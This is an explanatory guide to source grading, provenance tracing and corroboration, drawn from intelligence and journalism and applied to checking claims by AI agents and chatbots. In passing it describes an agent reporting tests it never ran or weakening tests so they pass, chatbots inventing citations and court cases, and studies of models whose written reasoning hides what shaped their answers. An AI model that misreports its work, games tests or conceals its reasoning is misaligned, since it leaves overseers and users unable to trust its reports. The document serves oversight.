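Analysts pick whichever of these factors bear on the judgement in question. They may write their own descriptors for public sources, but for intelligence reports they must use the descriptor from the source document. If they change it substantially, they must say so and explain why. This rule makes it harder for a warning to get lost as a report passes from one person to another.

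A source summary statement does the same for all the sources behind a piece of analysis. It should cover the strengths and weaknesses of the whole set, which sources matter most to the main judgements, and which ones support or contradict each other. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but doesn't require them, and considers them more important for products that are more complex or cite more sources. A summary of the coding agent's report would show that all five claims rest on the same source until somebody checks them, which five separate grades could hide.

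The directive also requires the agency to keep a record for at least a year of any source that may disappear, such as a phone call or a chat transcript. If a product's judgements are meant to hold for a stated period, the agency must keep the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter.

### Citing an AI system

ODNI applied these ideas to AI in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed on 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that the standard replaced a non-public 2017 version and covers both generative AI and classification models, which sort items into categories. Under the standard, agencies are also to minimise sharing "unevaluated" open-source data. According to Pangea Research, the 2017 version did not mention AI.

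According to a compliance checklist by Ervin Zubic, *ICS 206–01*, an analyst who uses an AI-assisted source must document four things:

1. The name of the tool or system.
2. Performance metrics, such as precision (how many of the items it flagged were right) and recall (how many of the right items it flagged).
3. The origin of its training data.
4. The model version and any relevant parameters.

For generative AI, the prompt matters too. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* quotes the standard's sample descriptor for a generative AI source. It names an invented platform and gives the whole prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader could repeat that request but couldn't tell from the descriptor whether the answer was any good. The request for citations is also an unfortunate example because chatbots can invent them, as they did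 with court cases in 2023.

According to Pangea Research, the reason to ask about versions, settings and prompts is that changing any of them can change the output. Pangea Research also matches the entries to what an analyst would record about a human source: training data corresponds to the source's access, the accuracy rate to its reliability, and known failures and biases to its limitations. Comparing training data to access fits a model answering from memory better than it fits an agent. The coding agent's access to information about other components depends mostly on which files it opened, so a descriptor for claim 5 should list those files.

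The Naval Postgraduate School's *Citation Guide* instead tells students not to cite generative AI as a source of reliable information, but to find the information in credible sources and cite those. This is good advice for claims about the world when such a source exists. The engineer who wants to repeat claim 3 should read and cite the paper. But no publication lists the files the agent changed last night, so for claim 4 the choice is between consulting a log and citing the agent with its version, settings and record.

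### How well people use the grades

Research on the Admiralty Code suggests that raters may not grade the source and the claim independently. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several older studies. In 1968, Baker and colleagues found that raters mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. A decade later, Miron and colleagues found that raters may use the letter as a cue for the numeral, but not the reverse. Some matching is to be expected, because good sources tend to send true reports. But if raters take the numeral from the letter, the numeral adds almost nothing, and the reader will mistake one judgement for two that agree.

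People also read the codes inconsistently. In 1975, Samet gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they read reports with different grades and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. In the other, they assigned a probability to each grade. A captain who favored an A3 report over a C1 report in the first task should also have given A3 the higher probability in the second. In a third of cases, the two answers conflicted or were inconclusive, and the vast majority of the captains were inconsistent at least once.

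Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments. The first had 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts, 62 percent of whom already knew the scales. The second had 175 members of the public, 13 percent of whom knew them. Each person saw six grades with no report attached. Four were the extreme combinations A1, A5, E1 and E5, and the other two were either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. Participants used 100-point scales to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be and how likely they were to use it. They gave every rating except trustworthiness twice so that the researchers could measure each person's consistency.

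Both groups gave higher ratings when either the letter or the numeral was better, and the two had effects of similar size. Analysts thought an E1 report was more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but they rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. The public also found A5 more trustworthy but saw no clear difference in accuracy. Asking whether information is trustworthy seems to make people think about the source, even when the question is about the information. An overseer who wants a judgement about a claim should therefore ask colleagues how likely it is to be true rather than whether they trust it. In both experiments, accuracy ratings were the only consistent predictor of whether people said they would use the information.

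The results on mixed grades are harder to interpret. A 2023 study by an overlapping team had found that people's repeat ratings were less consistent when the letter and numeral disagreed. But Kelly and colleagues found that repeat ratings were most consistent for moderately mismatched grades such as A3 and, among the analysts, least consistent for perfectly matched grades.

Much of this is due to the scoring method. The 2023 method tended to give smaller errors for ratings near the ends of the scale, where matched grades like A1 usually fall, while the new method mildly penalises such ratings. When the team reanalysed the 2023 data, comparing only grades with similar average ratings, C3 was more consistent than E1 but not clearly more consistent than A5. They call the evidence inconclusive, which seems right.

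None of these experiments tested whether a grade was deserved. Someone can read A5 the same way every time and still be misled if the source didn't deserve the A.

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel made a broader critique in 2019, arguing that rating systems of this kind hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They recommended numerical estimates of how likely the information is to be accurate, closer collaboration between collectors and analysts, and re-evaluation as new information comes in. They also drew up questions for analysts to ask themselves while rating a report. The first recommendation is easier for someone overseeing an AI system to follow than for a spymaster, because a coding agent may make hundreds of checkable claims in a week, while an informant may send a dozen reports in a career, few of which anyone can verify.

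### Grading a model version on a kind of task

Those claims can supply a track record, meaning how often a source's past claims of a given kind, made under given conditions, turned out true. The kind of claim and the conditions matter because a model's record transfers poorly from one topic or wording to another, as Magnus and Šekrst found. A grade should therefore apply to one model version doing one kind of task under stated conditions, including the standing instructions, the tools the model could use and the rough length of the task. Without these details, a grade such as "the company's coding agent is a B" is too vague to be worth recording.

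The agent's track record also has to be based on claims that somebody checked, and those claims should be chosen at random. An engineer will underestimate the agent's reliability by checking only suspicious claims, and overestimate it by counting every claim nobody complained about as true.

A short record of correct claims is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If *n* randomly chosen claims from an agent are all correct, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. That limit is nearly 10 percent after 30 correct claims and 1 percent after 300. This assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely, which is optimistic for software that may repeat the same mistake everywhere.

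That creates a trade-off. Suppose a company has checked 200 claims, spread evenly across five versions and four kinds of task. Keeping the groups separate leaves ten claims in each, and even ten correct out of ten is compatible with an error rate of 26 percent. Pooling them gives a more impressive number, but one that doesn't describe any particular version on any particular task. A sensible compromise is to keep the groups separate and write the count beside the letter. Each new version then starts at F, however good its predecessor was, and the predecessor's record serves as a hint about where to look first.

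In the running example, suppose the engineer's company has checked a sample of earlier claims this version of the agent made while working on similar repairs with the same tools. The engineer has rerun the 412 tests, which passed, and has done nothing else. The counts are invented.

| Claim | Earlier claims of this kind that held up | Grade | Reason for the numeral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It fixed the fault | 34 of 40 | B2 | The passing tests support it, but may not cover the fault |
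| 2. All 412 tests pass | 60 of 60 | A1 | The engineer's own run confirms it |
| 3. The fix follows the cited paper | None checked | F6 | Nobody has opened the paper |
| 4. It changed nothing outside the project | 25 of 25 | B3 | It fits the agent's past behaviour, but nobody has looked |
| 5. No other component is affected | 20 of 25 | C6 | Nobody has examined the other components |

Claim 4 gets a B despite its perfect record because 25 claims are too few for an A. Claim 5 gets a C, "fairly reliable", because an error rate of one in five is well short of "more often than not unreliable". That is a fair use of NATO's wording, but the label is less informative than the count and sounds too reassuring when a mistake could take down another team's software.

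The letter no longer matters for claim 2, because the engineer has seen the tests pass and would believe the claim even if the agent were an E. If someone later found a log entry of the agent writing to a file in another project, claim 4 would become a B5. The B would stay until the engineer had confirmed the error and added it to the record, since changing the letter at once would repeat, in reverse, the habit that Miron and colleagues found. A simple safeguard is for the person choosing the numeral to do so before seeing the letter, which software can compute from the record.

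A short descriptor should accompany the table. In ICD 206's terms, it might state that the agent had access to this project but not to most of the company's other code, that nobody has validated its use of research papers, and that its developer trained it partly on human ratings, which may reward reports that sound complete.

### Withdrawing a grade

Sources sometimes turn out to have made things up, and lowering a source's letter grade for future reports does not correct the old ones. Intelligence agencies respond with a fabricator notice, an official warning to other agencies that a source has invented information. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued one in May 2002 about an Iraqi defector whose account had seemed to support that of Curveball, the main source on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories. But the agency did not recall the defector's earlier reporting. A presidential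 commission found in 2005 that his claims still appeared in a national intelligence estimate in October 2002 and in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. ODNI's list of policies now includes a memorandum (2020-200-1) on standards and procedures for revised or recalled intelligence products.

Science has the same trouble with retractions, the notices journals use to withdraw published papers. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in the biomedical literature that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4 percent, acknowledged the retraction, so most of the citing authors either didn't know about it or didn't tell their readers. The figure doesn't measure how many conclusions were wrong, because some passages may have cited the retracted paper for something harmless.

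In both cases the warning was available to those who needed it, but it was in the source's file, and the people at risk were reading documents that had already used the source. They needed a list of everything that relied on the source. Citations with unique identifiers make such a list possible. For AI, a provision of the U.S. Code on models used by intelligence agencies calls for minimum guidelines for tracking which neighbouring systems and processes are affected when a model is retrained or retired. The same list could be used when a model is caught fabricating. Records must also be kept long enough. ODNI's one-year minimum for chat transcripts would be too short if the fabrication were discovered in the fourteenth month.

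Suppose the engineer discovers that the agent once reported passing tests it had never run. This is worse than an ordinary mistake, such as misreading one line of output, which would lower the agent's success rate a little. It shows that the agent can produce the usual report without doing the work, and its other test reports would have looked the same either way. The engineer needs to review the agent's earlier claims whether or not it "lied."

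The engineer should first reopen claims of the same kind, made by the same version under similar conditions, that nobody confirmed at the time. Confirmed claims can stand because they no longer depend on the agent. In the running example, claim 2 would stand and claim 4 would be reopened. The engineer should then sample the agent's other statements about its own work, such as which files it read, since the same failure could easily affect those. Claims about the world come later if they cite something a person can look up. Decisions that relied on a reopened claim must be reopened too, starting with those where an error would do the most damage.

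The track record should also exclude any test report that someone counted as correct based on the agent's own summary, because that entry isn't evidence of the agent's reliability. Removing such entries might reduce the record from sixty correct out of sixty to twelve out of twelve, which no longer supports an A.

The notice is more urgent for a fabricating model than for a fabricating informant, because an informant is one person, usually working for one service, while thousands of companies may be running the same version of a model. A fabrication that one company discovers is evidence about all the copies, especially those doing similar work with similar tools. If an overseer keeps the discovery private, the others will go on relying on a grade that they would withdraw if they knew. Other versions from the same developer warrant a fresh sample of checks, though not the same presumption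 that they fabricate. A corrected version starts at F like any other, and the first claims to check are its reports of test results.

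## Tracing a claim back to what it rests on

Claim 3, that the fix follows a method in a paper, got an F6 because nobody had opened the paper. A reporter who heard a claim like that would ask, "How do you know that?" A good answer gives the reporter something to check beyond the speaker's word. If the speaker says "I saw it," the reporter can ask where they were standing. If the speaker says "my brother told me" or "it's in the contract," the reporter can talk to the brother or read the contract.

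A claim's *provenance* is the chain from it back to the observation, document or computation it rests on. Hardwig pointed out that someone at the end of such a chain must have the evidence. Tracing a claim means looking for that end, which may not exist.

### What newsrooms do with the answer

Reporters separate what a witness saw from what the witness heard from others. A neighbour who says that the police shot a man may have watched it from a window or read about it later on a phone, and the statement alone doesn't show which. If the neighbour only read about it, the reporter looks for someone who saw it. Reporters also ask to see the actual documents, because a description of a document is only another person's account of it.

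Published stories give readers some of this information. News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* explains that most articles name the source of a key fact and often give a job title, which shows why that person would know. Readers lose this information when a source is anonymous, so news organisations limit the use of anonymous sources. The Associated Press (AP) bans anonymous opinion and speculation, and allows anonymous information only if it is vital to the story. According to Poynter's *Romenesko Memos*, there must also be no other way to get the information, and the source must be knowledgeable and reliable. AP tells its reporters to describe the source as specifically as possible, to give the source's motive where relevant, and to say how they obtained any leaked documents that a story depends on.

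RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance from an American association of broadcast journalists, suggests that reporters tell their managers who a confidential source is before the story airs, so that at least one other person can trace the claim to its source even though the audience can't. A newsroom that repeats another outlet's anonymously sourced story should credit that outlet and describe its sources as clearly as it can, so that nobody mistakes a repeated claim for a new one.

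Some magazines employ fact-checkers, who mark every factual statement in a draft, ask the writer what it rests on, and then consult the notes, recordings, documents or people the writer names. Asking the writer whether each statement is right would be much quicker, but a writer who made a mistake in the draft will usually repeat it when asked.

### Leaving the page

Fact-checkers also have to judge sources they have never heard of. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and search for information on social and political issues.

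The historians and students tended to stay on an unfamiliar site and judge it by what they found there, including easily faked features such as an official-looking logo. The fact-checkers left the site after a glance and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*.

One task used the websites of the main professional body for American paediatricians and a much smaller group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* reports that many of the historians went by fonts and footnotes, and that several wrongly decided the breakaway group was the more reputable one, while the fact-checkers did not make this mistake. The historians went wrong partly because they are used to trusting footnotes. That habit serves them well in scholarly publishing, where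 reviewers and editors keep some check on footnotes, but nobody does this for an unfamiliar website.

Readers who leave the page to check a claim also need to search well. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students read laterally but forgot to put quotation marks around exact phrases, or clicked on whatever ranked highest. The fact-checkers practised "click restraint", looking over the search results before choosing one. Digital Promise notes that the fact-checkers spent longer on the results than the other groups and were the most selective and most accurate.

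The study had only 45 participants, too few to give precise rates for historians or students in general. But its main lesson also applies to AI systems, whose answers often come with neat footnotes that no editor has checked.

### Curveball

The Curveball case shows what can happen when nobody traces a claim back to its source. The source of the reports about mobile weapons laboratories was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. The Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* explains that Germany's intelligence service controlled access to him and passed his information to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA sent almost 100 reports from him to other American agencies.

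The Germans refused to let American officers question him, supposedly because he spoke no English and disliked Americans. The presidential commission that investigated the failure found that the DIA's human-intelligence branch never tried to vet him either. The branch saw itself as a "conduit" and left the job to the analysts who read the reports. Those analysts judged his story consistent and technically plausible, but they had no way to check whether he had been where he said he was. Each office could therefore assume that another had done the vetting.

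Several warnings reached the CIA but went no further, or grew weaker on the way up:

- In May 2000 an American official met Curveball for a medical evaluation. The official noticed that he seemed badly hungover and spoke excellent English. This reached senior operations staff in writing on 4 February 2003, the day before Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations.
- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
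- That autumn, according to a CIA division chief, a representative of the service handling Curveball said over lunch that he might be a fabricator.
- In December 2002 CIA officers argued over whether to rely on him. The summary written the next day led with the reasons for thinking him credible.

The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders passed any of these doubts to Powell. The October 2002 intelligence estimate gave readers little reason to suspect a problem. It attributed its claims about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources, although nearly all the reporting came from Curveball. It also described him as "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible.

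One of Curveball's claims could have been checked before the war. He had described trailers moving in and out of a site, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. Two foreign services pointed this out in 2001. Analysts dismissed it, guessing that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive American satellites. When CIA officers questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. By then the agency also had travel records showing that he had been abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 people. American officers could hardly have got those records before the invasion, but they could have pressed the Germans much earlier to ask him about the wall.

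German officials later told the Los Angeles Times that his information had been vague, mostly secondhand and impossible to confirm. They had an obvious interest in saying so by then, but a CIA station had reported before Powell's speech that the Germans could not verify his account. American analysts, though, had found his reports impressively detailed. Whether the reports were vague or detailed, a reader several steps from the source could not see how much of the account was secondhand.

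The same commission described a simpler failure involving documents. American agencies had received three reports, one of which purported to contain the "verbatim text" of an agreement for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. The US embassy in Rome obtained copies of the papers in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency got them, it quickly recognised them as forgeries. They contained misspellings and forged signatures, and one gave 7 July 2000 as a Wednesday when it was a Friday.

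### Where a model's claim comes from

A coding agent or chatbot can make a claim on four kinds of basis.

| Basis | What an overseer can trace the claim to | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nothing specific, though a source may turn up in a search | The information is out of date, or the model has blended several sources |
| A retrieved page | The page, as it stood when the system fetched it | The page is wrong, or doesn't contain the claim |
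| A tool's output | The command and what it returned | The agent ran the wrong command or misread the result |
| None | Nothing | The model made the claim up, though it may happen to be true |

The same chatbot can switch between answering from its training data and searching the web without telling the user. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) gives an example from January 2026. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen." Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the chatbot had probably failed to search the first time.

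A larger test by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much searching matters. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC News reports from the same day. In a comparison, accuracy was 51 to 61 percent with search turned off and 89 to 97 percent with it on. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would score about 20 percent. The chatbots' training ended before the events, so without search they must have inferred many of their correct answers from background knowledge and the wording of the options, rather than from any report of the event.

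When the chatbots had search on, more than 70 percent of their errors came from finding the wrong source or none that was relevant. Once a chatbot had the right page, it nearly always extracted the right answer. An overseer can therefore catch most errors on questions like these by checking which page the chatbot used. The problem was worst in Hindi, where accuracy fell to 79 percent and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

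### Invented sources and real sources that don't fit

An AI system can cite a source that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim. An invented source is usually easier to catch, because a search won't find it. Somebody has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim.

The best-known study of AI answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent. Gemini raised the overall sourcing figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with at most 24 percent for each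 of the others.

The 31 percent includes answers with invented sources, answers with no sources, and answers whose real sources didn't contain the claim. The journalists found convincing links to pages that had never existed, some apparently on their own sites, but the study has no separate count of these. Finland's broadcaster, Yle, called another common fault "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it. Of 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12 percent had significant problems with the quotation, such as altered or invented words.

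One of Gemini's answers shows how citations can fail to lead back to a claim's source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The Radio France segment Gemini described was satire. For another claim, Gemini named a Wikipedia page that "references sources". That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. A reader who followed every step would still not know who first made the claim.

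CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a narrower test that the Tow Center ran in February 2025. Researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries incorrectly. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. The test only covered finding an article from its text, so it doesn't show how often the tools' ordinary answers were wrong.

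A link that leads to an error page may be invented, or the page may have been removed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguished the two cases by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy, they counted the link as invented. Across ten systems, between 5 and 18 percent of links failed, and between 3 and 13 percent were probably invented. The archive is incomplete, so some links counted as invented may once have worked.

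The split also hints at how a system works. Every dead link from four OpenAI models appeared to be invented, which suggests that the models composed addresses without visiting the pages. About 65 percent of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had once been real. Google's deep research agent cited more links per question than any other system, at 113, but also had the highest rate of invented links.

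Most of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, and newer results are better in some respects. In Suzgun and colleagues' study, the four best chatbots answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On a later day's questions, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percent when they had to answer without options. Small false details in a question lowered accuracy more, to between 19 and 70 percent. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers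 were accurate, but the chatbots credited sources inconsistently and sometimes presented old information as current.

Readers still need to open the source even when answers become more accurate on average. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

### Asking the source to vouch for itself

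In 2023, a lawyer for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, doubted the cases ChatGPT had given him and asked ChatGPT whether they were real. Taking his doubt back to the source of the claim was a worse mistake than failing to click on a citation. When Avianca's lawyers could not find several of the decisions in Mata's brief, the judge ordered his lawyers to produce them, and they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written.

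An answer is evidence for a claim only if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. ChatGPT could produce "yes, the case is real" whether the case was real or invented, because it checked nothing. The reassurance and the supposed decisions came from the same process that had invented the citations, so they added no evidence that the cases existed. Searching a legal database for one of the case names would have taken a minute.

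Follow-up questions can still help. A reply from ChatGPT that it had invented a case would have given the lawyer good reason to stop and check. Asking where to find a decision is better than asking whether it is real, because the answer gives the lawyer something to look up.

A model can usefully check its own citations if the check consults something outside the model. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that contacts each web address and looks it up in a web archive. The share of dead links in their answers fell from between 5 and 16 percent to below 1 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged. Even a perfect score on this check only establishes that the pages exist, so somebody still has to read them.

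### Logs, summaries and written reasoning

For an agent's claims about its own work, the closest equivalent to a web source is a log, a record that software makes of each command, file change and result as it happens. The coding agent writes that all 412 tests pass after the test run is over, while the log entry comes from the program that ran the tests. If the two disagree, the engineer should believe the log unless there is a specific reason to think it is faulty.

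A log is better evidence than a summary for the same reason that a recording of an interview is better evidence than the reporter's write-up. The writer of a summary chooses what to include, and can leave out a failed attempt without writing anything false. In January 2003, less than two weeks before Powell's speech, the CIA asked for transcripts of the questions put to Curveball and his answers, having relied until then on other people's accounts of them. Three days later, the local station was still trying to get the transcripts.

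A log that the agent can edit is only another statement by the agent, so separate software should write the log and store it where the agent can't change it. The log can still miss relevant actions. If the agent could also change files by running a script, a record of every file it changed through its editing tool isn't enough to check claim 4. A log can also show that 412 tests passed even if the agent had weakened three of them, so somebody needs to read the changes as well.

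Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning explains the answer only if it helped to produce it, which is Šekrst's causation condition. Similarly, editors value a reporter's notebook because the reporter filled it in before anyone questioned the story, but the notebook is useful only if it records what the reporter actually relied on.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. In the other cases the models gave some other justification, often at length, and an overseer would have seen only a plausible argument.

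Models could easily use those hints without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found later in 2025 that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. So written reasoning is probably most informative about long, difficult work and least about a simple choice, such as which answer will please the user. The percentages come from older models and may not hold for current ones.

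The engineer can use the agent's reasoning to find things to check. A line such as "I'll skip the slow tests" is a good reason to check which tests ran. The engineer learns much less from finding nothing suspicious.

### Following claim 3 to the end

Suppose the company's software sometimes loses a customer's order when two arrive at once. The agent reports that its fix follows a method in a paper, and gives the authors, title, year and a link. The engineer needs to find out whether the paper exists, whether it describes this method, and whether the method suits this software.

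To see whether the paper exists, the engineer searches for the title on the publisher's site or in a library index, and confirms that the authors, title and year belong to the same work. Recognising the names isn't enough, because an invented reference can contain real details. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) found that invented references in 50 recent surveys of language-model research recombined real bibliographic details into papers that don't exist. Only about 0.14 percent of the references were invented. An earlier version of the study had put the figure at 17 percent because of errors in extracting and classifying citations, so anyone whose search fails should check again before accusing the agent of fabrication. The engineer also checks for a retraction, and finds that the paper is real and hasn't been retracted.

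Next, the engineer checks the log and finds that the agent opened only the paper's abstract, which mentions locking a record while one order changes it. The agent must have drawn its account of the details from training or something else it read, or made it up. The engineer then reads the paper's method section and compares it with the new code, step by step. They match, so claim 3 is true as worded.

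The method may not work here despite the match, because the paper explicitly assumes that a single server handles every order. The company uses three, and a lock on one server doesn't stop the other two from changing the same record. The 412 tests passed because they all run on one machine.

The engineer can now raise claim 3 from F6 to F1, since the paper confirms it, and should note beside it that the method assumes a single server. The letter stays at F because one checked citation is too short a record to change it. Claim 1, that the agent fixed the fault, drops from B2 to B5, and the engineer sends the repair back to the agent.

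## Finding a second source and testing its independence

The agent returns with a new repair that works across all three servers, and again reports that no other component is affected. The engineer can't trace this claim as they traced claim 3, because a claim that nothing went wrong anywhere doesn't come from a single document. They can instead look for *corroboration*, meaning support from a second source.

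How much a second source adds depends on its independence. Two sources are *independent* if their errors are unrelated once the truth of the matter is fixed. Independent sources may still agree nearly all the time, since two accurate sources will usually both be right. A second source adds less if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first.

### The two-source rule and circular reporting

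Newsrooms have a rule of thumb, best known from the Washington Post's Watergate reporting, that they don't publish what an anonymous source tells them until another source confirms it. Some still follow this "two-source rule". Michel Cormier, a Canadian news executive, told a parliamentary committee that his newsroom wanted at least two sources, and more for sensitive stories (openparliament.ca, 2017).

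AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* uses the stricter wording "more than one independent source". AP holds stories while reporters look for another source. It makes a rare exception when an authoritative figure provides information so detailed that, in the words of an older AP text, there is "no question of its accuracy". That exception looks risky after Curveball, whose reports impressed American analysts with their detail.

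Counting sources fails when one source's information arrives by several routes, which is called circular reporting. The forged papers about uranium from Niger are a well-documented example. The CIA issued reports on the supposed deal in October 2001 and February 2002. Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* notes that both came from one foreign government's intelligence service, widely reported to be Italian. CBS News lists another report in March 2002. Kelley's *Report backs uranium claim* says French and British intelligence also told Washington, "separately", about possible Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Niger. An analyst could have counted three governments that seemed to support the story.

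On 4 March 2003 the US government learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents that Washington had given to the UN's nuclear inspectors, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, as quoted by Talking Points Memo. Three days later the inspectors announced that the documents were forged. The CIA then concluded that its own original reports had relied on the same documents and recalled all three in April, according to the presidential commission's account, reproduced in *Niger Uranium, Some Background II* (2005). The Italian and French reports therefore came from a single source.

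The Butler report, a British inquiry, found that Britain's intelligence services had not relied on forged documents, so their intelligence may have been a real second source. But it supported only the weaker claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium, not the claim that Niger had agreed to sell it.

To expose the problem, somebody had to ask each service what its report was based on, because counting the reports could not reveal it. This is the previous section's question, asked of two sources at once. State Department analysts doubted the documents as early as October 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, but other agencies still repeated the claim.

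### How much a report should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 0.80 to 0.20, or 4 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

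A source that always reports "fine" is equally likely to do so whether or not there is a problem. Its report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds of a problem, however confident the wording. When ChatGPT assured Roberto Mata's lawyer that the invented cases were real, its assurance was almost no evidence that they were.

For claim 5, suppose that 80 percent of repairs like this one leave the other components alone. Call those repairs good and the rest bad. The agent reports "fine" for 95 percent of good repairs and for 40 percent of bad ones, perhaps because it often fails to open the component that breaks. All these numbers are invented. The calculation runs as follows:

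1. The prior odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
2. The likelihood ratio of the agent's "fine" is 0.95 / 0.40 = 2.375.
3. The posterior odds are 4 × 2.375 = 9.5.
4. As a probability, that is 9.5 / (9.5 + 1), or about 0.905.

The engineer asks another checker, which also reports "fine". If it is as good as the agent and errs independently, its report has the same likelihood ratio, and the engineer can multiply the odds by that ratio again. The odds become 9.5 × 2.375 = 22.56, and the probability is 22.56 / 23.56, or about 0.958.

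But suppose the checker shares the agent's blind spots. When the agent has reported "fine", this checker agrees in 97 percent of good cases and 85 percent of bad ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 0.97 / 0.85 = 1.141. The odds of a good repair become 9.5 × 1.141 = 10.84, and the probability is 10.84 / 11.84, or about 0.916. An engineer who assumed this checker was independent would put the chance of a bad repair at about 4 percent when it is about 8 percent.

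The same numbers applied to 1,000 repairs show where the difference comes from:

| Repairs that pass | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repairs, before any report | 800 | 200 | 0.800 |
| The agent reports "fine" | 760 | 80 | 0.905 |
| An independent checker agrees | 722 | 32 | 0.958 |
| A checker with the same blind spots agrees | 737 | 68 | 0.916 |

The agent lets 80 bad repairs through. The independent checker catches 48 of them, and the checker with the same blind spots catches 12.

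Using the agent's record on claim 5 as the prior would be a mistake, even though 20 correct out of 25 is also 80 percent. That record covers only repairs the agent had already called safe, so using it as the prior would count the agent's word twice. The record is a direct estimate of the 0.905. It is lower than that, but a record this short is compatible with any true rate from about 59 to 93 percent.

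An objection from either checker would change the engineer's belief far more than agreement does. The independent checker objects to 5 percent of good repairs and 60 percent of bad ones, so its objection would cut the probability that the repair is good from 0.905 to about 0.44. The checker with shared blind spots objects to 3 percent of good repairs and 15 percent of bad ones, so its objection would cut that probability to about 0.66. A second source that rarely disagrees can therefore be worth consulting, as long as nobody treats its agreement as strong evidence.

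### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong, since agreement on right answers might only mean that both models were good. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Some of the excess probably comes from wrong options that would seem plausible to anyone, but the agreement misleads an overseer either way. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

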